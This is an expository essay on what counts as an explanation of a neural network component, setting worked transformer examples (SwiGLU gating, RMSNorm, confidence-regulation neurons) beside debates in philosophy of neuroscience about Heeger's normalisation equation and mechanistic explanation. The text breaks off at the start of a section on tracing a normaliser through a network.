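# What counts as a satisfactory explanation of a neural network component

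## Components, operations and the question of what explains them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Developers choose a network's layout and training procedure, but training sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network does. No human decides what each part of the network is for, so researchers have to work it out afterwards. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes this work as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and then test them. This description leaves open what a hypothesis must contain to explain a part, and researchers disagree about the answer.

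Suppose a researcher is studying a language model, which predicts the next word of a text by giving every word in its vocabulary a score. The two leading words score 2 and 1. When the researcher disables one neuron and runs the text again, every score doubles, so the leading words now score 4 and 2. The ranking is unchanged, but when the model converts scores into probabilities, the top word's share of the two leading words' combined probability rises from 73% to 88%. So the working neuron spreads probability more evenly across words without changing the top choice. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports neurons with roughly this effect in several families of models. The researcher writes in a notebook that "this neuron performs normalisation".

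From the entry, a reader learns that the neuron scales all the scores together rather than raising the scores of a few particular words. The reader doesn't learn which texts activate the neuron, how one number inside the network can shrink every score at once (GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has 50,257 of them), or why training would have produced such a neuron. The entry might also be false. Normalising a signal means scaling it by a measure of its own size, or of the activity around it. The researcher saw the scaling but only inferred that it depended on such a measure. A neuron that halved the scores after every question mark, whatever their size, could have left the same evidence.

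An operation is a mathematical function that one can state without saying what its inputs stand for. Examples are gating, in which one signal controls how much of another passes, and normalisation. A component's role, by contrast, is what it contributes to the behaviour of the larger network. The notebook entry names an operation, and it is unclear whether this explains the neuron or only classifies it.

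### How a transformer turns text into scores

Language models are typically transformers. A transformer splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Every layer then reads from each token's vector and adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, the residual stream is the sum of the starting vector and everything the earlier layers added, so it makes sense to talk about one component's contribution as a term in that sum.

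Attention layers and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers alternate, and each writes to the residual stream. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which run in parallel. Each head reads information from the residual stream of one token and writes it to the residual stream of another. An MLP layer works on one token at a time. It contains neurons, typically about four times as many as the residual stream has entries. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, and adds a fixed vector multiplied by that number to the stream. After the last layer, the network normalises the residual stream and multiplies it by a grid of weights, the unembedding, to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total.

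A component is a unit that somebody proposes to explain. It can be a neuron, a head, a whole layer, or a direction in activation space learned from data. Many researchers came to prefer learned directions because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. More recently, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argued for returning to neurons and roughly estimated that 90% of those in one open model have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. This estimate depends on what counts as a correct description of a job.

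### A gated neuron, written out

Neurons in older transformers read the residual stream with one vector. Most newer models use gated neurons, which read it with two. *Prox* (2026), a paper on activation sparsity, names SwiGLU as the most widely adopted gated design, with Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral among the models that use it. Write x for the residual stream after normalisation, g for the neuron's gate vector, u for its other reading vector and w for its output vector. Then:

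activation = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

and the neuron adds activation × w to the residual stream. The dot product g·x is a single number, strongly positive when x has a large part pointing the same way as g. SiLU(z) equals z / (1 + e^(−z)), which stays close to z when z is well above zero and close to nothing when z is well below it.

When u·x is 2 and the gate input g·x is 5, SiLU gives about 4.97 and the activation is about 9.9. If the gate input is −5 instead, SiLU gives about −0.033 and the activation is about −0.07. The same value of u·x therefore has a large effect on the residual stream in the first case and almost none in the second.

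The formula is more complicated than the word "gate" suggests. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that an open gate also lets negative signals through. When g·x is 5 and u·x is −2, the activation is −9.9, so the neuron subtracts w instead of adding it. A gate input just below zero doesn't fully close the gate. When g·x is −1 and u·x is 2, the activation is about −0.54, which is small and has the opposite sign to u·x. Gerstner and Schütze found neurons for which this region matters. Also, flipping the signs of u and w together leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged, so calling one direction "positive" is partly a convention.

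### Normalisation, written out

The normalisation in many current models is RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper version of the older LayerNorm. LayerNorm subtracts the average of a vector's entries and then divides by their spread. RMSNorm skips the subtraction. In the form that *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026) gives, for a vector x with d entries:

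RMS(x) = √( (x₁² + … + x_d²)/d + ε )

yᵢ = γᵢ × xᵢ / RMS(x)

Here γᵢ is a learned scale for each entry and ε is a tiny constant that keeps the division stable. If every γᵢ is 1 and ε is ignored, the operation discards a vector's overall size and keeps its direction. For example, (3, 4, 0, 0) has an RMS of 2.5 and (6, 8, 0, 0) has an RMS of 5, and both become (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0).

If the last entry is changed to 12, making the vector (3, 4, 0, 12), the RMS rises to 6.5 and the first two entries come out as 0.46 and 0.62. They shrink only because the last entry grew. If the unembedding gives almost no weight to that entry, all the scores shrink together, which is essentially how the neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied work. Strictly speaking, then, the notebook entry attributes the normalising to the wrong part. The final normalisation layer does it, and the neuron increases the number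 that the layer divides by.

### What designers build in and what training finds

Every SwiGLU neuron multiplies one signal by a function of another, because a designer built that multiplication into the architecture. Saying that one of these neurons "performs gating" is therefore true but doesn't distinguish it from the others. Similarly, saying that a normalisation layer normalises doesn't distinguish it from other normalisation layers.

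Designers had some reasons for choosing these operations, but they could specify an operation exactly without knowing why it helps. For RMSNorm, Zhang and Sennrich reported stable training and running times 7% to 64% shorter than with LayerNorm. They also hypothesized that insensitivity to scale makes LayerNorm work, and tested this by removing LayerNorm's other ingredient. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, introduced SwiGLU and tested several gated layers in a transformer while holding its size and computation constant. After full training, the error on a fill-in-the-missing-text task (log-perplexity, where lower is better) was 1.636 with SwiGLU and 1.677 with the standard layer. Shazeer offered no explanation and credited the result to "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still described the theory behind the success of gated units as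 poorly understood.

A network learns how to use the operations its architecture provides. Gerstner and Schütze illustrate this with a hypothetical neuron whose gate vector g detects "the next word should be a verb", while u and w both lie along the direction for the word "review". When the network predicts a verb, the neuron strengthens whatever tendency towards or against "review" is already in the residual stream. When the network clearly doesn't predict a verb, the neuron does almost nothing. The architecture provides the multiplication, and training determines the condition and what it controls. An experiment could refute the claim that this neuron gates "review" on the prediction of a verb.

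The rescaling neuron is a more complicated case, because models learn in training to use a built-in normaliser, LayerNorm, in a way their designers did not plan. The neuron's effect also depends on LayerNorm. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that after LayerNorm was removed from GPT-2 models, disabling such neurons barely changed the models' error.

### Four facts one might want explained

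An explanandum is the specific fact that someone wants explained. The request "explain this neuron" leaves the explanandum unclear, because it could mean explaining when the neuron fires, what its firing does to the output, how it has that effect, or why training produced a neuron like it.

Sharkey and colleagues treat the causes of a component's activation and its downstream effects as separate problems. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pushes the model towards the word "John" both when the text concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John, so someone with only that description would know when it activates but not what it does. Because of cases like this,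 Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, characterise a neuron mainly by the computation it takes part in. They trace what drives it and what later neurons do with its output, and treat any resemblance among the texts that activate it as secondary.

"How" questions have no obvious stopping point. The rescaling neuron shrinks the scores by enlarging a divisor. It enlarges the divisor by writing a long vector in directions to which the unembedding is nearly insensitive. It writes that vector because earlier layers produced a residual stream that lines up with its input weights, and one can ask how they did that. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that this nesting is normal in sciences that study mechanisms, and that no single level is uniquely the mechanistic one.

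Answering a "why" question means looking outside the finished network to the pressures that shaped it. Yang and Wang (2020), in *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists*, compare training to evolution: one can understand how a system works and still ask why it works that way, and the answer lies in the objective and constraints under which it developed. For the rescaling neuron, a candidate answer is that training penalizes confident mistakes heavily. That could be correct even if the researcher had the mechanism wrong, and vice versa.

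### Marr's levels

Cognitive scientists sort such questions using a scheme that David Marr set out in 1982. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes the computational level as concerning the function of a neural system, the algorithmic level as concerning the series of computations that achieves the function, and the implementation level as concerning the neural substrate that carries out the computations. At the computational level, the rescaling neuron might keep confidence in line with the evidence. At the algorithmic level, it might divide the scores by a quantity that grows when the evidence is thin, and at the implementation level, it might add length to the residual stream along directions the unembedding ignores. "Normalisation" describes the algorithmic level, the division, which another network could perform for an unrelated purpose, such as preventing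 one large input from dominating the others.

The scheme can clear up disputes. Researchers had given conflicting accounts of small networks trained on modular addition, which is clock arithmetic (on a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2). *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) traced much of the confusion to people comparing networks at different levels. The circuits varied, but a more abstract description fitted all the networks.

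Marr's levels fit neural networks imperfectly. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that these networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation, since nobody wrote a program separable from the weights. It can also be unclear which system the levels describe. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) recounts that some earlier work applied them to the learning process, so "the algorithm" meant the training algorithm. For a component of a finished network, it has to mean the steps the trained network carries out.

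### Ablation and patching

Most evidence about what components do comes from interventions, which are deliberate changes to a value inside the network. An ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many texts. If a neuron's activation is 9.9 on some token and its average is 0.4, ablating it to the average means subtracting 9.5 × w from the residual stream, where w is the neuron's output weight vector, and then running the rest of the network. In activation patching, the experimenter runs the network on two texts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", and copies a value from one run into the other. If copying one head's output from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run moves the prediction from Paris towards Rome, that output carried something the prediction depended on.

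Intervention results can establish that a component matters without establishing what it does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls the first causal relevance and the second causal role, and warns that one intervention effect can be consistent with several accounts of the component. The effects are also hard to measure cleanly. After an experimenter ablates an attention head, later components can partly make up for the loss, by an amount that varies from input to input, so the observed change reflects their reaction as well as the head's contribution. Patching results can change with the choice of the second text and the measure of success. Hu and colleagues propose writing down the suspected operation, deriving what it implies for quantities not yet examined, and then checking those quantities.

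### Where the views part

Researchers disagree about how much more work the notebook entry needs. On the most generous view, it is already an explanation because it connects an obscure neuron to a well-understood operation that appears elsewhere. Researchers who think of explanation in terms of mechanisms want the operation traced to the parts and causes that produce it. Those who treat the entry as a causal hypothesis will accept it only after it has survived interventions that could have shown it to be false. Others object that an operation is uninformative until someone specifies what information it handles, including what the gate lets through and on what condition. Some researchers judge an explanation by compression and require the description to be shorter than the behaviour it accounts for. Pragmatists refuse to set a standard before they know the purpose. For example, an engineer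 who wants a less confident model may need to know very little about the neuron, while an auditor who has to rule out hidden behaviour may need to know a great deal.

Experiments can help answer three questions that underlie these positions. The first is whether a component's label predicts anything new. If "normalisation" is the right label, the rescaling should track the size of some signal on untested texts. A label that yields no such prediction only restates the observation. The second is whether evidence can single out one operation, since a fixed scaling, a gate and a true normaliser may all give the same output on every input in an experiment. The third is what range of inputs and activation levels an explanation is supposed to cover. A description can fit a neuron's strongest activations very well and fail on its weak ones, and researchers disagree about whether that is a defect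 in the description or an acceptable limit on its scope.

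## The view that naming the operation explains the component

The best case for accepting "this neuron performs normalisation" as an explanation comes from neuroscience. Neuroscientists have used one normalisation equation since 1992 and fitted it to very different nervous systems, and philosophers have argued at length about whether the equation explains the data it fits.

### A division that accounts for an anomaly

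Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, traces the equation to a problem in the study of vision. In 1962 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described "simple cells" in the cat's primary visual cortex. Each cell responds strongly to a small bar at one place and orientation. Hubel and Wiesel explained this preference by the arrangement of the cell's inputs from the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay between the eye and the cortex. Their account implied that a simple cell just adds up its inputs, so one could predict its response to any image from a map of its responses to small spots of light.

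Later experiments found an effect, called cross-orientation suppression, that Hubel and Wiesel's account can't explain. If a cell prefers vertical bars and an experimenter lays a horizontal bar over the vertical one, the cell responds much less than it does to the vertical bar alone. Under their account, the cell's inputs from the relay should be the same in both cases.

In 1992 David Heeger proposed that nearby cells in the cortex also inhibit one another, so that each cell's response is its own drive divided by a total for the neighbourhood:

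response of cell i = Eᵢ / (σ² + ΣE)

Here Eᵢ is the drive to cell i, ΣE is the total drive to all cells in the local population, and σ² is a constant that sets how much drive it takes before responses level off.

Suppose σ² is 10 and two cells receive drives of 8 and 2. The divisor is 20, so the responses are 0.40 and 0.10. If higher image contrast quadruples both drives, to 32 and 8, the divisor becomes 50 and the responses rise only 1.6 times, to 0.64 and 0.16. The first cell's response stays below 0.80 however high the contrast rises. The responses saturate, but their ratio stays at 4 to 1, so the pair still indicates the same orientation.

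Cross-orientation suppression follows from the same formula. Say a vertical bar gives the vertical cell a drive of 8 and the horizontal cell a drive of 0. The vertical cell's response is 8/18, or 0.44. Adding a horizontal bar raises the horizontal cell's drive to 8, and the vertical cell's response falls to 8/26, or 0.31, although its own drive hasn't changed.

The equation also has consequences beyond the anomaly. If the vertical cell's drive is 80 instead of 8, the same horizontal bar lowers its response only from 0.89 to 0.82, a loss of 8%, compared with 31% when the drive was 8. If the neighbours subtracted a fixed amount instead of dividing, the cell would lose the same amount at every level of drive. Chirimuuta credits Heeger's model with accurate quantitative predictions of cross-orientation suppression and many other findings.

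### One computation, many circuits

Heeger's equation does not specify what physically does the dividing. In 1994 Matteo Carandini and Heeger suggested shunting inhibition, in which inhibitory inputs make a cell's membrane leakier, so that a given input current changes its voltage less. The idea fitted some recordings, but it implied that blocking the inhibitory transmitter GABA with a drug would abolish cross-orientation suppression in the visual cortex, which did not happen.

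Researchers did propose better mechanisms, but in 2012 Carandini and Heeger also changed their claim. They presented normalisation as a canonical neural computation, meaning a standard operation that brains apply in many places to different problems. Another on their list is linear filtering, which takes a weighted sum of inputs. By then researchers had fitted the normalisation equation to the insect sense of smell, the retina, hearing, attention and the merging of information from several senses. The circuits behind it seemed to differ. Carandini and Heeger reported that blocking inhibition greatly weakens the suppression in the fruit fly's olfactory system, but not in the visual cortex. They concluded that these systems share the computation but probably not the mechanism.

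Chirimuuta uses this history to argue against David Kaplan and Carl Craver, who hold that a model explains only if its variables map onto the parts and causes of a mechanism. The argument starts from the premise that normalisation is multiply realised, meaning that physically different circuits carry out the same computation.

Chirimuuta infers from this that the physical details do little to explain why so many circuits follow one equation. A full account of the fly's synapses would have little in common with a full account of the cat's, and a reader with only those two accounts could easily miss that both circuits perform division. Chirimuuta compares this with phase transitions in physics, where very different materials near a critical point follow the same law with the same exponent. Physicists can show mathematically why the microscopic details don't affect that law, but neuroscientists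 have no such derivation, so something else has to explain why unrelated circuits follow the same equation.

### Why the computation is there

Chirimuuta's next premise is that efficient coding fills this gap. Efficient coding is the idea that nervous systems tend to represent information in ways that waste little signalling capacity or energy. Natural images are repetitive, since one can often guess a point from the points beside it, and in 1961 Horace Barlow proposed that early vision removes some of this repetition. In 2001, Odelia Schwartz and Eero Simoncelli used simulations to show that normalisation can reduce such repetition in the early visual and auditory systems by making neurons' responses more independent of one another.

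The two-cell example roughly illustrates how division reduces redundancy. Before the division, a rise in contrast quadruples both drives, so the two cells carry largely the same information about contrast. After the division, the same rise increases both responses by a factor of only 1.6, and they share much less of their variation.

An explanation of this kind starts from what a brain area has to achieve, works out what an ideal system would do, and compares the real system with the ideal. Wajnerman Paz (2017), in *Pluralistic Mechanism*, recounts a calculation by David Attwell and Simon Laughlin that applies this method to a neural code. Suppose a group of cells must signal which of 100 conditions holds. Each cell uses R units of energy at rest, and each active cell uses A more. With one dedicated cell per condition, the group needs 100 cells and uses 100R + A. If a pair of active cells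 stands for each condition, 15 cells are enough, because they form 105 different pairs, and energy use drops to 15R + 2A.

| Active cells per condition | Cells needed | Cost when A = R | Cost when A = 6.4R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 101R | 106.4R |
| 2 | 15 | 17R | 27.8R |
| 3 | 10 | 13R | 29.2R |
| 4 | 9 | 13R | 34.6R |

When active cells fire 0.62 times a second, A equals R, and using three or four active cells per condition takes the least energy. At four times a second, A is about 6.4R, and using two takes the least. So the calculation covers the code that a brain area uses and also implies how the best code would change if the cells had to fire faster.

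This matters because Chirimuuta's last premise concerns what makes something an explanation. The philosopher James Woodward proposed that an explanation must let us answer "what if things had been different" questions, by identifying conditions that would change the thing explained if they were changed. Chirimuuta argues that efficient coding passes this test even when a model mentions no parts. For example, the receptive fields of simple cells fit a formula called the Gabor function, a wave that fades out away from its centre. No term in the formula corresponds to a piece of a neuron, but the function minimises the combined uncertainty about where a pattern is and how fine it is. If the visual cortex had needed only the location, we would expect its receptive fields to have a different shape. For normalisation, Chirimuuta cites evidence that the best way to remove redundancy depends on the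 statistics of images, and that neurons can adjust quickly when those statistics change.

Craver and Kaplan accept Woodward's test, so it is awkward for them to reject explanations that pass it. Chirimuuta assumes that some process pushes nervous systems towards good codes, whether evolution, development or rapid adaptation, and leaves others to describe it. Chirimuuta's argument also supports the notebook entry less than it might seem to. On this account, an equation explains the simple cell only together with a demand that the equation meets. The word "normalisation" is useful shorthand for the two, but the researcher who studied the language model used the word without having either the equation or the demand.

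### Functions and the tasks they suit

Egan (2017), in *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms*, comes closer to defending the name alone. Egan calls an explanation function-theoretic if it accounts for a cognitive capacity by stating the mathematical function that the system computes. One example is the capacity to hold the eyes still at an arbitrary angle. People can do this for twenty seconds or more in complete darkness, so the brain presumably stores the angle. In Sebastian Seung's model, a network in the brainstem receives brief signals about eye velocity and adds them to a running total. If the eyes move 10° to the right, 4° to the left and 3° to the right, the total is 9° to the right, and the eyes stay there. The angle corresponds to the state of the whole network and to no single cell, so the model seems to fail Kaplan and Craver's requirement. Egan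 thinks that calling the network an integrator explains the capacity anyway.

On this view, naming the operation is explanatory because mathematicians understood integration long before anyone applied it to brains. Recognising the network as an integrator shows that its varied inputs and outputs follow one pattern, and lets us predict its outputs for inputs that nobody has tried. It also provides a standard of correctness. When a drunk person's hand overshoots a cup, we can say that the motor system miscalculated the distance from hand to cup. According to Egan, a purely physical description of the neurons cannot express the idea of a miscalculation.

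Egan adds, however, that to explain a capacity, the theorist must also show how computing the function contributes to it in the system's normal environment. David Marr had similarly wanted the computational level to explain why a system computes a function as well as what it computes, though summaries often mention only the "what". Shagrir (2010), in *Marr on Computational-Level Theories*, argues that the "why" serves a distinct explanatory purpose, which is to show that the function is appropriate for the task.

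Shagrir and Bechtel illustrate this with depth vision in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*. To judge depth, the brain has to match points in the left eye's image to points in the right eye's. With four dots in each image there are 16 possible pairings, and in Marr's example only four are correct. For the "what", Marr and Tomaso Poggio proposed that the visual system looks for a set of pairings in which each dot has at most one partner and the offset between partners changes smoothly almost everywhere. This finds the right matches because a point on a surface is in only one place at a time and most matter comes in objects with fairly smooth surfaces. In a world of spiky objects, the offset would jump almost everywhere, so even if a brain there computed the same function, there would be no reason to expect its matches to be correct.

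Shagrir and Bechtel criticise Egan's earlier papers for neglecting this half of Marr's account. Egan (2017) also asks for facts about the environment, so little of the disagreement remains. There is less agreement on how to show that a function suits a task. Shagrir and Bechtel look for a relation in the world that the computation mirrors. In edge detection, for example, the visual system computes where light intensity changes sharply, and reflected light changes sharply at the boundaries of objects. Rumana, in *Explaining Mechanism-Task Fit in Neuroscience*, proposes instead to ground the fit in the satisfaction of constraints.

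Explaining the neuron that flattens a language model's probabilities also requires explaining why the flattening helps. Lowering the model's confidence can help only where the next word is uncertain. If the model's texts consisted of one sentence repeated forever, the same neuron could perform the same operation and only add error. So even a correct description of the operation doesn't explain why the model predicts well.

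### Varied demands and varied mechanisms

Chirimuuta appeals to efficient coding to explain why normalisation is so widespread. Wajnerman Paz objects that normalisation serves demands about as varied as the circuits that carry it out. In the retina it keeps cells sensitive across a wide range of light levels. In the fly it helps to identify an odour whatever its concentration. Elsewhere it helps the brain to read out the direction of motion from many cells at once, makes stimuli easier to tell apart, picks the strongest of several competing signals, or removes redundancy. If the variety of circuits means that no single mechanism explains the spread of normalisation, the variety of demands also rules out explaining it by a single demand.

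Chirimuuta offers a general answer that could serve as a reply, roughly that all of these are ways of getting more information through cells with a limited range. This works well for the retina but badly for picking the strongest signal, which is meant to discard information. The objection seems right about the spread of normalisation, but it doesn't undermine explanations of particular cases. Removing redundancy can still explain why the early visual system normalises, and Wajnerman Paz agrees that such an explanation is as good as a mechanistic one.

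Wajnerman Paz also argues that efficient coding can't explain a brain area by itself. Showing that normalisation would be the best strategy for the area explains nothing unless the area uses it, and describing how the area does its job is mechanistic work. On this reading, Heeger's equation is a very sparse description of a mechanism. It includes the division, because the suppression would disappear without it, and omits the biochemistry, because a different biochemistry could produce the same suppression. Chirimuuta considers such a reading and rejects it because she thinks it obscures what the different systems share. The disagreement matters little to someone studying a single component, since both philosophers think that the equation has to be true of the circuit and that it can leave out a great deal.

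Kaplan (2017), in *Neural Computation, Multiple Realizability, and the Prospects for Mechanistic Explanation*, rejects the inference that because an operation can be realised in many ways, the details of each realisation are unimportant. Kaplan argues that this inference rests on confusions about the scope of mechanistic explanation and about what multiple realisation shows. The GABA-blocking drug illustrates the general point. Flies and cats use different circuits, so one mechanism won't explain suppression in both, but the fly's mechanism can still explain it in the fly. Nobody could explain why the drug weakens suppression in one animal and not in the other without describing the circuits.

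Chirimuuta can accept this, having claimed only that some questions call for a computational answer, and says that mechanistic models are more valuable for developing drugs. Chirimuuta also took mechanists to believe that more detail generally makes a better explanation, but Brun, Konsman and Polger (2024), in *How do Computational Models in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences Explain?*, point out that the mechanists Craver and Kaplan have since rejected that principle. The remaining disagreement is mainly about which question a researcher is asking.

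### Labels that only rename

A much older complaint appears in Molière's 1673 play *The Imaginary Invalid*, where a candidate for a medical degree explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which is just a power to put people to sleep. Calling a neuron a normaliser because it shrinks the scores may be no better. The notebook entry is worse in one respect, because it credits the wrong part of the network, while Molière's candidate correctly places the cause in the opium.

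Egan answers a modern version of the complaint, the charge that function-theoretic models merely describe behaviour. She replies that such a model is a hypothesis that the system produces its behaviour by computing the function, whereas Kepler's laws describe the planets' motion but the planets don't compute them. This difference is real but hard to define, as Richmond explains in *How Computation Explains*. Suppose a system computes a function whenever its successive states can stand for the function's inputs and outputs. Then a rock adds 5 and 7, because three of its successive states can stand for 5, 7 and 12. Computing a function in this sense can't explain what is special about a brain, since every rock does it too.

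Richmond's own response is to stop asking what makes something a computer, and to argue instead that computational terms are good tools for describing the causal structure of brains. Engineers similarly apply the equations of fluid dynamics to traffic jams, without believing that traffic is a fluid, because the equations capture how a jam develops. If so, a label's worth depends on the structure it helps a researcher describe.

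A label escapes Molière's complaint only if it implies more than the observation that prompted it. If researchers have seen only that a horizontal bar suppresses the response, the label "suppressive" adds nothing. Someone could adopt Heeger's equation because of cross-orientation suppression alone and then derive three more predictions, any of which could turn out to be false: that responses will saturate, that the ratio between two cells' responses will stay the same when contrast changes, and that suppression will weaken as the drive grows.

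If "normalisation" in the notebook entry means only that the working neuron halves the scores, it is a dormitive virtue, a name for the effect that doesn't explain it. To do better, the researcher would have to write down which signal's size matters, what gets divided by it and by what formula, and the system would have to work that way. The researcher could then use the entry to predict what the neuron does on texts they haven't tried. The entry still wouldn't explain why the operation helps the model, which is Marr's "why" question.

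### What carries over to artificial networks

Egan's view applies directly to artificial networks, since a function-theoretic description covers "both natural and artefactual computers", as when a pocket calculator and a person both add. Only what follows from the function itself transfers from one system to another. Egan discusses Colin Klein's worry about this, which is that steel and glass can both be brittle, but most of what metallurgists learn about brittle steel is useless for understanding brittle glass. Egan concedes that what we learn about circuitry doesn't transfer, but replies that what we learn about input-output behaviour does. If a group of artificial neurons obeys Heeger's equation, its responses will saturate and keep their ratios just as those of a cat's neurons do, but we can't infer from this which weights are responsible.

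The efficient-coding part of the case changes more for artificial networks. Chirimuuta has to assume an optimising process, whereas researchers know that a network was trained, what the training optimised and on which data. They can also repeat the training under different conditions, which they can't do with the evolution of the cat. For example, they can train a small model on different text, or with a different penalty for errors, and see whether the same motif appears. They can therefore use experiments to investigate Woodward's questions about why a component exists.

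However, training doesn't optimise for the same things as evolution. Attwell and Laughlin's calculation depends on the energy a cell uses when it fires. Standard language-model training penalises bad predictions but not neuron activity, so an argument from energy use doesn't apply unless developers add a penalty for activity. Arguments from redundancy may be stronger, but they need evidence that removing redundancy lowers the model's prediction error.

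The recurrence of a motif is also weaker evidence in transformers than in brains. Carandini and Heeger considered whether normalisation is everywhere in the brain because one standard circuit is, and rejected this because the circuits differ. In transformers that kind of explanation remains plausible, because designers copy gated neurons and normalisation layers from one model to another. Even the rescaling neuron, which is learned, relies on a normalisation layer that the models containing it share. It may recur because every model has to moderate its confidence, or because this layer makes one way of doing so easy to learn. Training models with the same objective and a different layout would help separate the two explanations.

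## The view that an operation must be traced to parts and causes

Mechanists hold that an equation such as Heeger's describes a cell's behaviour precisely but does not explain it until someone says which parts of the circuit its terms stand for. *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (Kaplan and Craver, 2011) turned this idea into a test, the model-to-mechanism-mapping requirement, or 3M. A model passes if its variables correspond to parts, activities or organisational features of the mechanism that produces the phenomenon, and the dependencies between those variables correspond to causal relations in that mechanism.

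To pass 3M, someone who offers Heeger's equation as an explanation has to say what in the cortex carries the total drive, ΣE, and what lowers a cell's response when that total rises. Without those answers, the equation is like Ptolemy's astronomy, which Craver uses in *When mechanistic models explain* (2006) as an example of a model that predicts without explaining. Ptolemy's circles predict where the planets appear in the night sky, but they don't explain why the planets move.

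3M is narrower than its critics have often supposed. Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, illustrate this with a balloon that pops because it is heated with a hair dryer. The ideal gas law helps explain why the balloon popped, since it relates the heating to the change in volume, but it can't explain why gases expand when heated, because it only states that fact more exactly. 3M applies only to the question about gases in general, whose answer must describe how the parts produce the regularity.

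"Normalises" works the same way. Saying that the network divides scores by the size of the residual stream, and that a neuron had just increased that size, explains why a word's score fell on a particular token. It doesn't explain why scores fall whenever the stream grows, because it only restates that fact. Chirimuuta's argument from the many realisations of normalisation concerns a third question, which is why so many different circuits show the same regularity.

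Craver defends the standard on practical grounds, arguing that someone who knows the parts can tell when a regularity will break down. He cites Daniel Povinelli's experiments, in which chimpanzees used a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a trap in its floor. Only three of seven learned to avoid the trap, apparently by following the rule "insert the stick at the end furthest from the peanut". When Povinelli turned the tube over, so that the trap was on top and harmless, those three kept following the rule. A researcher who knows only that a component normalises has a similar rule and cannot tell when it will stop applying.

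### Sketches and filler terms

Craver calls an incomplete model of a mechanism a mechanism sketch. A gap in a sketch does no harm if a question mark or an empty box marks it. Craver warns about filler terms, such as "encode", "inhibit", "process" and "represent", which name an activity without describing it. These terms are harmless if scientists remember that they are placeholders, or can replace them with something already understood, as biologists can with "coding" in DNA. Otherwise, scientists have only an illusion of understanding.

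In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the nerve impulse in the squid's giant axon. One can derive many electrical properties of neurons in many species from these equations, but Hodgkin and Huxley insisted that the equations did not explain the impulse. According to Craver, they knew their understanding of the mechanism was still a sketch, which later researchers filled in.

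"Normalises" and "gates" are filler terms when the speaker cannot replace them with a description of the operation. For a normalisation layer, "normalises" stands for a few lines of arithmetic, and for a SwiGLU neuron, "gates" stands for the neuron's formula, so neither word hides how the operation happens. But if a researcher says that an attention head "gates" a signal because ablating the head changes the signal, or that a neuron "normalises" because the scores shrink when it fires, the word stands for an unknown process. These terms may be more misleading than "encode", because a reader who knows the exact formula for the layer can easily assume that it also describes the neuron.

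### What the label left open in the visual cortex

More than thirty years after Heeger published the normalisation equation, neuroscientists are still working out the circuit behind it. In *Neuronal heterogeneity of normalization strength in a circuit model*, Song, Ruff and colleagues (2026) describe the physiological basis of normalisation as unclear. They study why some cells normalise much more strongly than others, which the label "normalisation" doesn't explain.

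They measure strength with an index. They add a cell's firing rates for two images shown separately and divide by its rate when both images appear together. A cell that fires 20 times a second for one image, 10 for the other and 20 for both has an index of 1.5, while a cell that simply adds its responses has an index of 1. If both images drive the local population equally, by an amount S, and drives add, then Heeger's equation gives every cell the same index:

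index = (σ² + 2S) / (σ² + S)

When σ² and S are both 10, this value is 1.5 for every cell. But in recordings from two areas of the macaque visual cortex, V4 and MT, it varies widely between cells.

Song and colleagues simulated a circuit that produces a similar spread. Cells representing the primary visual cortex feed a second layer of excitatory and inhibitory cells that also connect to one another. They split the current entering each second-layer cell into excitation from the first layer, excitation from neighbours and inhibition from neighbours. Normalisation strength was closely related to the inhibition and only weakly to either kind of excitation. Strongly normalising cells received relatively more inhibition when both images were present. The spread was narrower in networks with weak connections within the second layer.

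The circuit also predicts how cells' responses vary together from one trial to the next, which Heeger's equation doesn't cover. In the simulation, cells with similar normalisation strengths varied together more than cells with different strengths, and the researchers found the same pattern in the macaque recordings. A version of the circuit with more synchronised activity produced a different pattern, so the match was not guaranteed. Still, the currents are simulated, and other circuits might fit the same recordings. The model lies somewhere between what Craver calls a "how-possibly" model, which describes a mechanism that could produce the phenomenon, and a "how-actually" model, which describes the one that does.

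### Tracing a normaliser through a network

Researchers can read every weight and activation in an artificial network, so they can attempt the mapping directly. The neuron that flattens a language model's probabilities is a good test case. For simplicity, suppose the model uses RMSNorm with every learned scale set to 1.

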